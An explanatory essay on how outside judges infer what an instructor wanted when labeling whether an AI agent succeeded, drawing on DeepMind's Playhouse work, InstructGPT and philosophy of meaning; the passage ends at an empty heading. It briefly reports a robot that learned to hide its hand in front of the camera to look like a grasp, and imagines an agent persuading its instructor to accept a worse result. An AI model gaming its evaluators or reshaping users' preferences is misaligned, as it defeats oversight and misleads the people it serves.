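# How third-party judges infer an instructor's intent when labeling agent success

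## The instructor, the agent and the outside judge

An AI agent is a system that acts on a request instead of only answering it. For example, a robot arm might clear a table, or a program might book a flight in a web browser. Developers train and test agents with labels, which are people's judgments of whether the agent did what it was asked. The person who writes the label usually didn't make the request, so the label depends partly on a guess about what the requester wanted.

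Suppose a person in a living room says "Put the mug near me," and the agent carries the mug across the room and sets it on a table three metres from the speaker's chair. Later, a stranger watches the recording and has to mark success or failure. The agent failed if the speaker wanted to drink without getting up, but succeeded if they only wanted the mug out of the kitchen and somewhere in their part of the room. The words and the recording are the same in both cases. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) uses almost the same request, setting a cup down "near you", to explain why programmers cannot simply write a rule for success in everyday tasks.

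### Three roles and some notation

The instructor (some authors say principal) is the person who makes the request, and the agent acts on it. The judge, also called an annotator, rater or labeler, labels the agent's behavior and may be a person or another AI model. A label is first-party if it comes from the instructor and third-party if it comes from anyone else.

Instructor, agent and judge are roles, and one person can hold two of them. In the DeepMind project, human "setters" gave instructions inside a simulated playhouse, the agent tried to carry them out, and raters watched recordings afterwards and marked moments of progress or regression. The team trained the agent on these third-party labels. When it later tested the trained agent live, the setters themselves reported whether each interaction had succeeded, so part of the testing relied on first-party labels.

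Let $g$ be the intended goal, the outcome the instructor wanted when making the request, whether or not the words fully state it. Let $u$ be the utterance and $c$ the context, which covers where the instructor is sitting, what the two parties said earlier, and what each knows the other knows. Let $\tau$ be the agent's behavior from start to finish, including the final state of the world. True success depends only on $\tau$ and $g$, through a function $S(\tau, g)$ that equals 1 if the behavior achieves the goal and 0 if it doesn't. The judge needs $u$ and $c$ only as evidence about $g$, which it can't observe.

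The judge has to work with $\hat\tau$, the behavior as the judge perceives it, and $\hat g$, the judge's estimate of the goal. A third-party label is then

$$\ell = S(\hat\tau, \hat g).$$

A first-party label is $S(\hat\tau, g)$. The instructor can still misperceive the behavior but does not have to guess at the goal. (Instructors can also be vague about their own goals or change their minds, which complicates the question of what a label ought to measure.)

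In the mug example, let $g_1$ be "within reach" and $g_2$ be "in my part of the room". If the agent leaves the mug on a table three metres away, then $S(\tau, g_1) = 0$ and $S(\tau, g_2) = 1$. The request is incomplete because its words fit several outcomes that the instructor would not value equally. A wrong guess at the goal leads to a wrong label only when the candidate goals disagree about the behavior. If the agent had put the mug in the instructor's hand, every judge would have marked success under either reading.

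A judge who guesses well can still produce bad labels. Suppose seven in ten people who say "near me" in this situation mean $g_2$. A judge who knows this and always picks the likelier reading will mark every three-metre delivery a success and be wrong about three instructors in ten.

Published notation often doesn't distinguish $u$ from $g$. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) define a verifier as a function $V(g, \tau)$, but their $g$ is the natural-language task, such as an instruction to book the cheapest flight on a given date, which is $u$ in the notation above. Unless the instruction fully specifies the intent, the judge still has to guess it, because the labeling question is whether "a reasonable user" would consider the task done. They acknowledge that when someone asks for a restaurant table through Resy and the agent books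 it through OpenTable, some users would be content and others would not. They assume that the user mainly wants the table and will be flexible about the platform unless the request rules that out. This is a sensible default, and it applies the same $\hat g$ to every user.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) separates the request from the underlying task. A language model plays a user with a detailed profile, reads a task description that the agent never sees, and writes the request in that user's own words. In one case, an older user hiring a freelancer asks the agent to confirm a fixed price before sending anything, and the agent stops before sending the offer. The automatic checker, whose criteria come from the original task, scores this as a failure, while the simulated user gives it five out of five. Stops that the user had asked for account for 11.2% of the cases in which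 the rewritten requests lost points. Simulated users also withheld the top rating from some runs that met every requirement of the original task. They gave it to 62.7% of such runs when the agent had received the rewritten request, and to 84.1% when it had received the original wording. Because these users are models, their ratings are a stand-in for first-party labels. The freelancer case still shows the role of $g$ in $S(\tau, g)$, because the same behavior passes or fails depending on whose goal the scorer applies.

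### Two ways to get a label wrong

The two hats in $S(\hat\tau, \hat g)$ mark two mistakes a judge can make. A judge can misread what happened, such as whether the mug reached the table. Even a judge who gets that right can misread what the instructor wanted, such as whether the table was near enough.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives a classic example of the first mistake. Human evaluators were rewarding a robot for grasping objects, and the robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object, where it blocked the camera's view and looked like a successful grasp. Nobody disagreed about what grasping meant. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

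Model judges often make the same kind of mistake. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested thirteen vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, on whether they could tell if 2,197 recorded robot attempts had succeeded. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 2025, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model labels correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. In one episode, some grapes look held from one camera angle but are plainly still on the table in two others. The model judging that episode had all three views and answered "success".

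Better evidence helps with the first mistake. Cropping the images to the region that decides the outcome raised the best model's score slightly, from 0.773 to 0.797. It is much less clear whether better evidence would help with the second mistake. Another camera could measure the distance from chair to mug to the centimetre, but the judge would still have to decide whether three metres counts as near. Footage of the instructor stretching for the mug and giving up would help a great deal, because it would give the judge information about $g$.

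In practice, the two mistakes are hard to tell apart. One model judge wrote in its reasoning about a toy left at the mouth of a drawer, "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" and never settled the question. The cause could be the camera angle or ambiguity about what "in" requires. Navasardyan and colleagues offered such cases as illustrations and did not count them.

In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), DeepMind's team reviewed 100 episodes in which annotators had marked a human player as failing a task. In 59, the player was at fault, most often for never attempting the task. In 11, the annotator had mistakenly marked a success as a failure. In 15, the annotator had been strict about what completion required. For example, one rejected an arrangement of potted plants because some lay on their sides. The other 15 were ambiguous, mainly because people disagreed about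 colors or about how many objects were in the room.

The 15 strict verdicts look most like misread intent, since the judge demanded something the instructor may not have cared about. But the researchers, not the instructors, decided what counted as too strict, so that classification is also a third-party judgment. The color disputes may or may not reflect misread intent, because whether an off-white cushion is "the white one" depends on the lighting as well as on how the instructor uses the word.

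The two mistakes can cancel out. Suppose the agent leaves the mug in the instructor's part of the room, but the instructor wanted it within reach and it isn't. A judge who wrongly believes that anywhere in that part of the room would do, and also wrongly believes the mug never left the kitchen, marks a failure, and the instructor agrees. Agreement on a single episode is therefore weak evidence that the judge understood the request. The misread goal is the mistake that matters from here on, and it is easier to miss because even a perfectly clear recording doesn't show it.

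### How labels become a reward

A reward model is a model that developers train on labels so that it can score behavior no judge has looked at. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, describe the robotic version as an evaluator that takes a task specification and some evidence of what the robot did, and returns a judgment such as a success probability or a degree of progress. In the simplest case the model receives $u$, whatever part of $c$ the record preserves, and $\tau$. It outputs a number $r_\theta(u, c, \tau)$, and training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ until those numbers predict the judges' labels. Where judges compare two attempts instead of grading one, as in Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the difference between the two scores stands for the log odds that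 a judge prefers the first:

$$P(\tau_A \text{ preferred to } \tau_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_\theta(\tau_A) - r_\theta(\tau_B))}},$$

with $u$ and $c$ the same for both. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the agent, step by step, so that its behavior earns higher scores. Some developers skip the human labels and use a vision-language model's verdict directly as the reward, which puts that model in the judge's role.

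The true goal $g$ appears nowhere in this chain. If judges habitually take "near me" to mean "in my part of the room", the reward model will learn to give a mug three metres away a high score, even when the next instructor wants it within reach. *RoboReward* (2026) explains that scoring a failed attempt too high can teach the agent to repeat the mistake, and scoring a successful one too low leaves it with less to learn from. Its examples are mistakes of perception, but the same applies to mistakes about intent, because the training algorithm uses the score regardless of which kind of mistake produced it. The accuracy a reward model needs depends on its use. Liang and colleagues point out that picking the best of several finished attempts only requires scores that rank them correctly, whereas in training the agent optimizes against the score.

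### Why the instructor rarely does the judging

Developers could avoid guessing at $g$ by asking the instructor, but they mostly don't, in large part because of the cost. DeepMind's live evaluation paired each agent with human setters for about 2,200 five-minute episodes, or more than 180 hours of play per agent. In the team's alternative, the Standardised Test Suite, each agent takes over partway through a fixed set of recorded scenarios, and annotators skim the resulting videos. That cut the human hours by a factor of more than six and let the team evaluate 5.5 times as many agents a month with a quarter fewer annotators. Some of that saving comes from skimming a video instead of playing an episode, and an instructor could skim too. Even paid outsiders become expensive at scale. A single robot-learning experiment can produce thousands of attempts, which is why Navasardyan and colleagues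 find developers having a model judge them instead.

Replay creates a different obstacle, because the setter gave the recorded instruction to another player and never saw what the new agent did with it. Each agent in the Standardised Test Suite produced 1,600 new recordings, and the team evaluated more than 500 agents, so tracking down the original setters to judge the recordings was impractical. Replay also removes evidence of the setter's intent, since the recorded setter does nothing after the agent takes over. A live instructor who wanted the mug within reach would probably say "closer, please", and a judge watching the video would learn a lot from that.

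When requests come from logs, the judge usually can't ask the instructor what they meant. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model from OpenAI, largely on prompts that customers had typed into a web interface. They asked the labelers, about 40 contractors, to infer the user's intent as best they could and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. They acknowledge that a labeler's interpretation could differ from what the user intended.

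Web search researchers faced this problem earlier. Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, assumed that nobody could identify the people behind logged queries and ask them for ratings, so they had paid assessors contribute 23,530 queries from their own search histories. This worked, but assessors never returned many of the assigned judgments, so each experiment could use only 39% to 55% of its queries. The contributed queries also had about half the spelling-error rate of a random sample from Google's logs. People seem to volunteer their tidier requests, which is a problem if outsiders tend to misjudge the untidy ones.

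Privacy precautions can also leave the judge with less context. Ouyang and colleagues filtered personally identifiable information out of their training prompts, and Chouldechova and Mease encouraged contributors to leave out anything highly personal or confidential. These precautions are reasonable, but details that identify a person can also reveal what the person meant. For example, a judge who knew that the instructor could not easily stand up would read "near me" differently.

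Finally, developers want every agent to face the same test. DeepMind's team found that live setters gave somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents, and that scores varied between participants and even for the same participant across sessions. Fixed scenarios remove the first problem, and shared instructions for judges can reduce the second. OpenAI, for example, wrote detailed guidance for its labelers and answered their questions in a shared chat room. This consistency helps when comparing two agents, but instructors can still differ in what they mean. If a rule defined "near" as within two metres, every outside judge would mark the mug a failure, even when the instructor was happy with where it was.

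## What a success label is supposed to measure

So far, success has meant achieving the intended goal $g$. A judge asked only "Did the agent succeed?" may instead assess, for example, whether the agent followed the instruction literally or whether the instructor would be pleased.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could align with: the user's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behavior reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and moral values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) adds that AI researchers often confuse these, and that a reward function can encode any of them. We therefore can't tell from a reward model's scores which one the judges had in mind. When someone judges a single request, five candidates matter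 most, and they only partly overlap with Gabriel's six.

### Five candidates and one mug

The literal content of a request, meaning what its words conventionally mean, is a poor measure of success. According to *Saying, meaning, and implicating*, the philosopher Paul Grice tied his technical sense of "say" closely to this conventional meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example of someone who asks "Could you close the door?" An agent that answered "Yes" but didn't close the door would have satisfied only the literal content. Gabriel gives the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got what he literally asked for.

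The literal wording of an instruction also does not always settle whether an agent succeeded. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) revisits a 1958 debate between the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller about a rule banning vehicles from a park. Hart thought such a rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by uncertain ones. On his view, a mug half a metre away is clearly "near me" and one three metres away is uncertain. Fuller thought the wording alone could never determine an outcome, so even the half-metre case would depend on something besides the word.

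Speaker meaning is what a particular person means by their words on a particular occasion. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) proposed that a speaker means something when they intend an utterance to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. Suppose you want a greedy visitor to leave. If you point to the door, you mean something in Grice's sense, because the gesture works by getting the visitor to recognize what you want. Throwing a pound note out of the window doesn't count, because it works even if the visitor doesn't realize you want them to leave.

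Grice later refined the account for requests, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Someone who says "Close the door" intends the hearer to think that the speaker intends the door to be closed, and to form the same intention partly for that reason. In the mug example, speaker meaning is the arrangement the instructor is trying to get the agent to aim for by making the wish known. If the instructor meant "within reach", a mug three metres away fails, even if "near" could be read to include that distance.

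Instructors also have a further goal that the request serves. Grice excluded this goal from speaker meaning. If a speaker intends an effect E and expects E to lead to F without relying further on the hearer recognizing that intention, only E is part of what the speaker means. Here E is having the mug within reach, and F is having a hot drink without getting up.

Endorsement is what the instructor would accept on seeing the result. It resembles Gabriel's informed preferences but requires less information, since the instructor has seen one outcome and may be badly informed about everything else. However, an agent can influence what the instructor accepts. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, so a measure of satisfied preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want. An agent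 that left the mug on the far table and then persuaded the instructor that a short walk was beneficial would meet this standard.

Finally, a label can measure compliance with the developer's policy, regardless of what the instructor wanted. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or also other people's preferences and well-being. For example, the maker of a household robot might forbid it to put hot drinks where a small child could grab them.

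Suppose the instructor means "within reach" and wants a hot drink without getting up. In one episode, a toddler wanders up to the instructor's chair while the agent is in the kitchen, and the agent leaves the hot tea on a table three metres away. In another, there is no child, and the agent puts the mug at the instructor's elbow, but the tea is cold.

| What the label measures | Hot tea three metres away, toddler at the chair | Cold tea at the instructor's elbow |
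|---|---|---|
| Literal content | Borderline | Success |
| Speaker meaning | Failure | Success |
| Further goal | Failure | Failure |
| Endorsement on seeing the result | Success, because the instructor is relieved | Failure, because the instructor would rather have heard that the tea was cold |
| Developer's policy | Success | Success |

$g$ is defined at the moment of the request, which rules out endorsement and policy. In most cases $g$ is what the speaker meant, and the further goal helps a judge work that out. When an agent satisfies one but not the other, as with the cold tea, a single label can't record both results.

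### Three reasons to listen to a judge

Developers also have to decide why a judge's answer should count at all. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three reasons. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning with human feedback, the usual name for the training method described earlier.)

On the extension model, annotators stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every case themselves. Designers can overrule any annotator they disagree with. On the evidence model, annotators supply independent evidence about some fact, so it is irrational for designers to ignore them. The fact may hold regardless of opinion, such as whether a medication dosage is correct, or it may concern a community's views, such as whether people find a phrase offensive. On the authority model, annotators' decisions bind the designers because of who the annotators are.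 Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" that represents the wider population and can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer.

These models lead to quite different labeling projects.

| Model | Whom to choose | How to word the question | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to reproduce the designers' judgments | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare with the designers' own answers, or measure agreement between annotators | A single yes or no usually suffices, because disagreement is noise |
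| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Ask whether the output is true, given what the annotator knows | Measure agreement between annotators | A single yes or no usually suffices |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who are good at detecting those views | Ask whether most people would find the output offensive | Avoid both agreement and the designers' answers as tests | Keep the percentages, because the spread of opinion is the fact in question |
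| Authority | A random, representative group | Ask what the system should be allowed to do | Avoid both agreement and the designers' answers as tests | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Coyne reads InstructGPT as a case of extension. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They compared prospective labelers' rankings with their own and tended to reject people who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. But Coyne also points out that the researchers asked prospective labelers how well they could identify speech that is sensitive for different groups, which makes sense if labelers are independent sources of evidence. The instruction to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" also left it unclear whether labelers should apply company policy, community standards or their own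 views. Coyne suggests that this kind of vagueness may partly explain why annotators in such projects often disagree.

This reading fits the project's overall design, but the researchers also told labelers to infer what the user intended. Coyne accommodates this by allowing that designers may prefer to track something outside themselves, such as an objective standard or a community's judgments. In these nested cases, the project should use the design that suits the outside target and annotators who can track it. By the same reasoning, if OpenAI's researchers wanted labels that followed each customer's intention, agreement with the researchers was a good screening test only to the extent that the researchers could infer those intentions themselves.

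### The fact in question is one person's intention

Judging on behalf of a particular instructor looks most like the evidence model, because there is usually a fact for the judges to find out that doesn't depend on their opinions. But this fact is about what one person had in mind at one time, which changes each of the four design choices.

Judges who know the instructor or the situation are better than a representative sample, which gives useful background on what people usually mean by "near me" but may be wrong about this instructor. The question for judges should be what the instructor wanted when making the request, not whether the result was good. The best check is the instructor's own verdict on a sample of episodes. That question also needs careful wording, because an instructor who is asked "Are you happy with this?" will say whether they endorse the result, not whether it is what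 they originally wanted. A split among judges is worth recording because it may mean the request was incomplete, but the share of judges who voted for success is not the probability of success.

Agreement between judges is a much weaker check because it shows only reliability, which is how consistently judges agree with one another or with themselves. It doesn't show validity, which is how well a label measures what it is meant to measure, here success by the instructor's intended goal. If eleven judges all take "near me" in its likelier sense, "in my part of the room", they will agree on every three-metre delivery and still be wrong about the three instructors in ten who meant something else.

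More judges help only if their mistakes are at least partly independent. Condorcet's jury theorem, which Coyne mentions as a reason for taking majority votes on matters of fact, covers the ideal case. If each judge is right with probability $p > \tfrac{1}{2}$ and the judges err independently, the majority of an odd number $n$ of judges is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

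With $p = 0.7$ and $n = 11$, this is about 0.92. The eleven judges of the mug stay at 0.7 because they all share the same wrong guess. Outside judges usually see the same words and recording, and often share assumptions about what people want, so real panels probably fall well short of the ideal.

When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question with a right answer, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on a share $d$ of episodes, their error rates add up to at least $d$ and average at least $d/2$. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If each comparison had a single right answer, they were wrong on average at least 13.7% of the time, so their accuracy was at most about 86%. The agreement rate limits how accurate judges can be on average, but it doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because judges who always agree could be right every time or wrong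 every time.

### When the words, the wish and the purpose come apart

Suppose the instructor says "mug" but means the glass of water beside it, and the agent brings the mug. The agent has failed at the intended goal, but a judge who has only a transcript will probably, and reasonably, call it a success. Grice held that we take speakers to mean what people normally convey by their words unless we have a good reason to think otherwise, such as learning that the speaker never knew the normal usage. A recording that showed the instructor looking at the glass might give the judge such a reason. The agent may also have had no way of knowing about the slip, so a developer who wants to know both whether the agent reached the goal and whether it was at fault for missing it has to ask judges these questions separately.

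Instructors can also be unsure what they intended when they make a slip. Grice describes a man who plans to throw a letter in the dustbin but absent-mindedly takes it to the post. As he lifts his hand to post it, he might say that he never intended to, or that he must have intended to after all.

The instructor may change their mind while the agent is working. If they call out that they'd rather have their tea in the kitchen, they have made a new request, and the judge can assess the agent's actions before and after it against the goal that applied at each point. If they change their mind silently, the agent can bring the mug within reach, achieve $g$ as it stood at the time of the request, and still disappoint them. The label could instead follow the instructor's latest wish. *Constructive Alignment* gives this some support, warning that alignment to a snapshot of someone's preferences can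 misrepresent their longer-term commitments. But it would reopen the loophole in which the agent earns a success by changing what the instructor wants. At the very least, the judge needs to know whether the agent prompted the change.

The instructor who asks for the tea doesn't know it is cold, so the request defeats its own purpose. Gabriel points out that intentions can be irrational or misinformed even when people express them clearly. Marking success encourages agents to hand over cold tea without comment, while marking failure may encourage them to override clear requests. Most people would want the agent to mention that the tea is cold, but neither label identifies that omission as the problem. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, which seems right here. One label can record whether the agent did what the instructor meant, and another whether this served the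 instructor's purpose. Harmful requests also need a policy label, since an agent could satisfy both the meaning and the purpose of a request it should have refused.

### Requests with no definite intention behind them

Instructors often haven't settled what they want, though all of this assumes they have. Someone who says "near me" has probably not chosen a maximum distance. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions belong to larger plans, which are typically partial, with details that people fill in as they need them.

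Philosophers of language have made a stronger version of this point. *Underspecification and Communication* (Buchanan, 2024) discusses a chemist who looks at a row of test tubes arranged from tallest to shortest and says that some of the tall ones contain acid. An assistant can understand this perfectly well even though the chemist has no particular cut-off for "tall" in mind. Buchanan has argued that such gaps can arise in virtually any context-dependent use of language, which would include many requests to AI agents.

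*Collective Communicative Intentions in Context* (Peet, 2023) argues that the speaker in such a case intends no single reading. Before a party, Chet tells his housemate Tim that every beer is in the bucket. He could mean every beer they bought at the corner store, every bottled beer for the party, or several other things. The argument assumes that you can't rationally intend something unless you can rationally believe you will achieve it, and that you can't intend something while being indifferent to whether it happens. Chet has given Tim no way to pick out one reading and doesn't care which one Tim settles on, so he doesn't rationally intend Tim to recover any particular one. Likewise, an instructor can't expect an agent to infer a limit of 1.4 metres from "near me", and presumably never intended one. If $g$ doesn't include a limit, there may be no fact about whether three metres satisfies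 $g$, in which case a judge who labels the episode is reporting a fact that doesn't exist.

Asking the instructor may not help. Grice noticed that in a few of the hardest cases, when we ask speakers afterwards what they meant, their answer is "more like a decision" about how to take the words, rather than something they remember.

The objection is correct about some episodes, but it doesn't undermine labeling in general. A mug half a metre away satisfies every limit the instructor could plausibly have had, and a mug still in the kitchen satisfies none. Let $G$ be the set of precise goals that fit everything the instructor had settled at the time of the request. Then a label can take three values:

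$$\ell^*(\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S(\tau, g) = 1 \text{ for every } g \in G, \\ 0 & \text{if } S(\tau, g) = 0 \text{ for every } g \in G, \\ \text{undetermined} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the instructor had settled everything relevant, $G$ has one member and this is the ordinary $S(\tau, g)$.

Applying the rule requires distinguishing indifference from indecision. An instructor who would be equally happy with the mug on the left or the right of the chair has a definite goal that either side satisfies, so a mug on the left is a success. Putting "on the left" and "on the right" into $G$ as rival goals would wrongly make the result undetermined. Indecision is closer to what the philosopher John MacFarlane describes, in an account that Buchanan discusses. We call 2 mm of facial hair stubble and wouldn't call 10 mm stubble, but we haven't decided whether the word applies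 at 5 mm. A mug three metres away may be the same kind of case. Buchanan thinks that MacFarlane's account fails to cover cases like Chet's beer, and that vagueness and underspecification need different explanations.

"Undetermined" also has to be kept separate from "I can't tell". A judge who can't tell lacks evidence about an intention that may have been definite, and more context might settle the matter. More context won't help if the intention was never definite. Outsiders will often struggle to distinguish these cases, so judges could easily end up choosing "undetermined" when they are only unsure. Peet's own solution to the puzzle, which treats a typical utterance as backed by a cluster of partial intentions, suggests a graded label instead. A developer could weight each reading by how far the speaker intended it. But a score of 0.7 could then mean either that the speaker partly intended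 the reading or that the judge is 70% confident about a definite intention, so the judge would also have to record the reason for the number.

Someone may still need a yes-or-no answer. Coyne argues that where no independent standard settles a question, the evidence model no longer applies, and either designers' preferences or legitimate authority has to decide. An instructor is entitled to decide now that three metres is fine, because the request is their own, but an outside judge can only predict what the instructor would decide. A fixed rule such as the two-metre limit would also give an answer, but the label would then measure the developer's policy.

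## How annotators are asked to label agent behavior

Judges can rarely answer "undetermined". Most of the well-documented labeling projects ask for one of two answers and handle unclear requests another way, such as by removing them before judges see them. The projects differ in how much of an episode they show the judge.

### Marking progress in the Playhouse

DeepMind's Playhouse project, published in 2022, is a useful early example because the team published its instructions to raters. A setter either invented a request or improvised on a prompt such as "Ask the other player to hand you something". The solver who carried it out was a person, an agent, or an agent with a human co-pilot who took over when it was clearly failing. Raters marked progress and regression while viewing the solver's view and the dialogue, and could skip back and forth. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with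 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per five-minute episode. Episodes had 1.2 raters on average, so most had no second rater's marks to compare with the first's.

Raters marked a moment as positive when the solver completed an instruction or came closer to completing it, and as negative when the solver made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. For "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom", positive moments included picking up the duck and entering the bedroom, and negative ones included wandering into another room and knocking things over. Clarifying questions could also earn a positive mark, for example if the setter asked for "the ball" in the box and the solver asked whether that meant the white or the red one. The guidance gave no example of a rater who was unsure which ball the setter wanted.

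To mark progress, annotators have to guess the route as well as the goal. A solver that walks into the kitchen may be lost, or may be heading for a duck it saw there. The team warned that annotators tend to make local judgments, which could teach agents to avoid a step that usually looks like regression, even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

A rater can also misread the goal and still get most of these marks right. In the project's live tests, setters gave about 3.5 instructions per episode, which suggests roughly four marks per instruction. A rater who misunderstood "near me" would still be right to reward the agent for finding the mug, picking it up and carrying it out of the kitchen. Only the last mark would be wrong, so the share of correct marks would overstate how well the rater read the setter's intent.

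### Turning marks into a reward

Earlier projects mostly asked people to compare two attempts. Two free-form Playhouse episodes can involve different rooms, conversations and tasks, which makes them hard to compare, so the team compared moments within a single episode. They took a positive mark between two moments to mean that the rater preferred the later one, and a negative mark to mean that the rater preferred the earlier one. They called this the inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model. Bradley–Terry is the usual name for the paired-comparison formula given earlier, and "inter-temporal" means across time.

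Let $x_{\le t}$ be the images and dialogue up to time $t$, and let $U_\theta(x_{\le t})$ be the reward model's estimate of how well the episode is going at that point, which the team called utility. For each pair of moments, let $x^{+}$ be the history up to the preferred moment and $x^{-}$ the history up to the other one. Training minimizes

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(U_\theta(x^{+}) - U_\theta(x^{-})\big)\Big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

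(This version follows the team's description in words, and the published equation arranges the signs differently.) The loss is small when the preferred moment has the higher utility. Suppose the solver picks up the orange duck and the rater marks this as progress. If the model's utility rises by 2, the loss is about 0.13, and if it falls by 2, about 2.13. The team ignored pairs of moments that had both positive and negative marks between them.

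The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U_\theta(x_{\le t+1}) - U_\theta(x_{\le t}).$$

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial utility. An agent therefore gains nothing by picking up the duck and dropping it again, provided the drop lowers utility by as much as the pickup raised it.

The algorithm also uses the absence of marks. When a rater left no marks between two moments, training penalizes the squared difference between the moments' estimated utilities, which pulls the estimates together. This makes sense if nothing important happened, but training does the same when a rater leaves a moment unmarked because they can't tell what the setter wanted.

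The team created some negative examples without raters. For about a third of episodes, they either paired the recording with another episode's instruction or gave the solver another episode's instruction, which almost always produced a mismatch between instruction and behavior. These examples train the model to connect behavior with the wording of a request, but they can't help when two setters use the same words and want different things.

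Live setters reported success in 89% of their interactions with the finished agent. That was about 93% of the rate for human players and significantly higher than the rate for an agent that had learned only by imitation. Another agent, trained on hand-written rewards for six scripted tasks, did well on those tasks but poorly on people's own instructions. The raters' marks therefore improved success as instructors themselves judged it, which is fairly strong evidence that the marks were useful overall. We can infer little about ambiguous requests, because the success rate doesn't separate them from clear ones.

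### One verdict per recording

In the companion Standardised Test Suite, annotators gave a single verdict on each recording. People still had to do the scoring because, according to DeepMind's summary of *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, nobody knows how to write a program that scores answers to a question like "What are you looking at?"

The team chose 160 scenarios from recordings of two people playing together. In each one, the simulator first makes the agent repeat the original solver's actions, then lets it act on its own for a set time. An annotator places one marker on the video, at the first moment of either success or failure. If the agent fails before it succeeds, the annotator marks a failure. An instructor who only cares where a mug ends up might forgive an early mistake, so under this rule the annotator's verdict can differ from the instructor's even if the annotator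 understands the goal perfectly.

One scenario uses the instruction "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". It is slightly unclear whether the pillow is a tool or part of the description. In one continuation, the agent picked up the yellow candle and touched it to a cushion, which fails on either reading.

To monitor annotators, the team mixed in reference episodes that had what it called "true labels", and annotators reached close to 90% balanced accuracy on them. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* does not identify who supplied these labels. If the reference episodes were agent continuations like the others, the original setters had never seen them, so the labels probably came from researchers or trusted annotators. In that case, the 90% figure measures how closely annotators matched another outside judgment, not how accurately they judged what setters wanted.

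The team also compared annotators' verdicts with those of live setters. Each agent had one score from the test suite and another from setters who had interacted with it. The Spearman correlation between the two scores was 0.81, where 1 means they rank the agents identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The correlation with the setters' scores was only 0.64 for scripted tasks that a program scored, and 0.46 for a measure of how well agents predicted recorded human actions. The p-values for these two weaker correlations imply that the team compared only about 20 agents.

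A correlation of 0.81 is good evidence that annotators can rank agents roughly as setters would. It doesn't show how often an annotator and a setter would agree about a single episode, because each data point is a whole agent and the two scores came from different episodes. A ranking can survive many wrong labels. Suppose an agent truly succeeds at rate $q$, annotators mark a share $m$ of real successes as failures, and they mark a share $f$ of real failures as successes. The agent's expected score is

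$$q(1-m) + (1-q)f = f + (1-m-f)\,q,$$

which rises with $q$ whenever $m + f < 1$. If $m = f = 0.3$, an agent that truly succeeds 50% of the time scores 50%, and one that succeeds 70% of the time scores 58%. The order is correct although three labels in ten are wrong.

This calculation assumes that annotators make the same mistakes at the same rates for every agent. Suppose one agent usually leaves mugs three metres away and another always hands them over. If annotators misread "near me" as "in my part of the room", they will wrongly label the first agent successful, and the ranking may change. The gap between 0.81 and 1 doesn't measure annotators' mistakes, since live setters chose their own instructions and tended to give weaker agents easier ones.

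### Detectors that learn the majority's answer

Du, Konyushkova and colleagues at DeepMind (2023) later trained automatic judges on these verdicts. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, they fine-tuned the vision-language model Flamingo on 546,887 recordings from the same simulated household. They cut the recordings into short clips and paired each clip with a question, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?", and a yes-or-no answer. When raters disagreed about a recording, they used the majority's verdict. They set the moment of success at the median of the frames chosen by the raters who had marked one. The detector therefore learned the same answer from a two-to-one split as from a unanimous vote, and the minority's reading was left out of the training data.

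The detector reached 83.4% balanced accuracy on new recordings of familiar tasks and 85.0% on familiar tasks with new agents. On unfamiliar tasks, its accuracy was only 59.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. The unfamiliar tasks included arranging objects in a square, while training had covered only shapes such as arcs and triangles.

Du and colleagues put human-level accuracy at around 88% and attribute the shortfall to disagreement between raters. Like the detector's scores, this figure measures agreement with other outside judges, not with the people who set the tasks.

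### Inferring intent from a prompt

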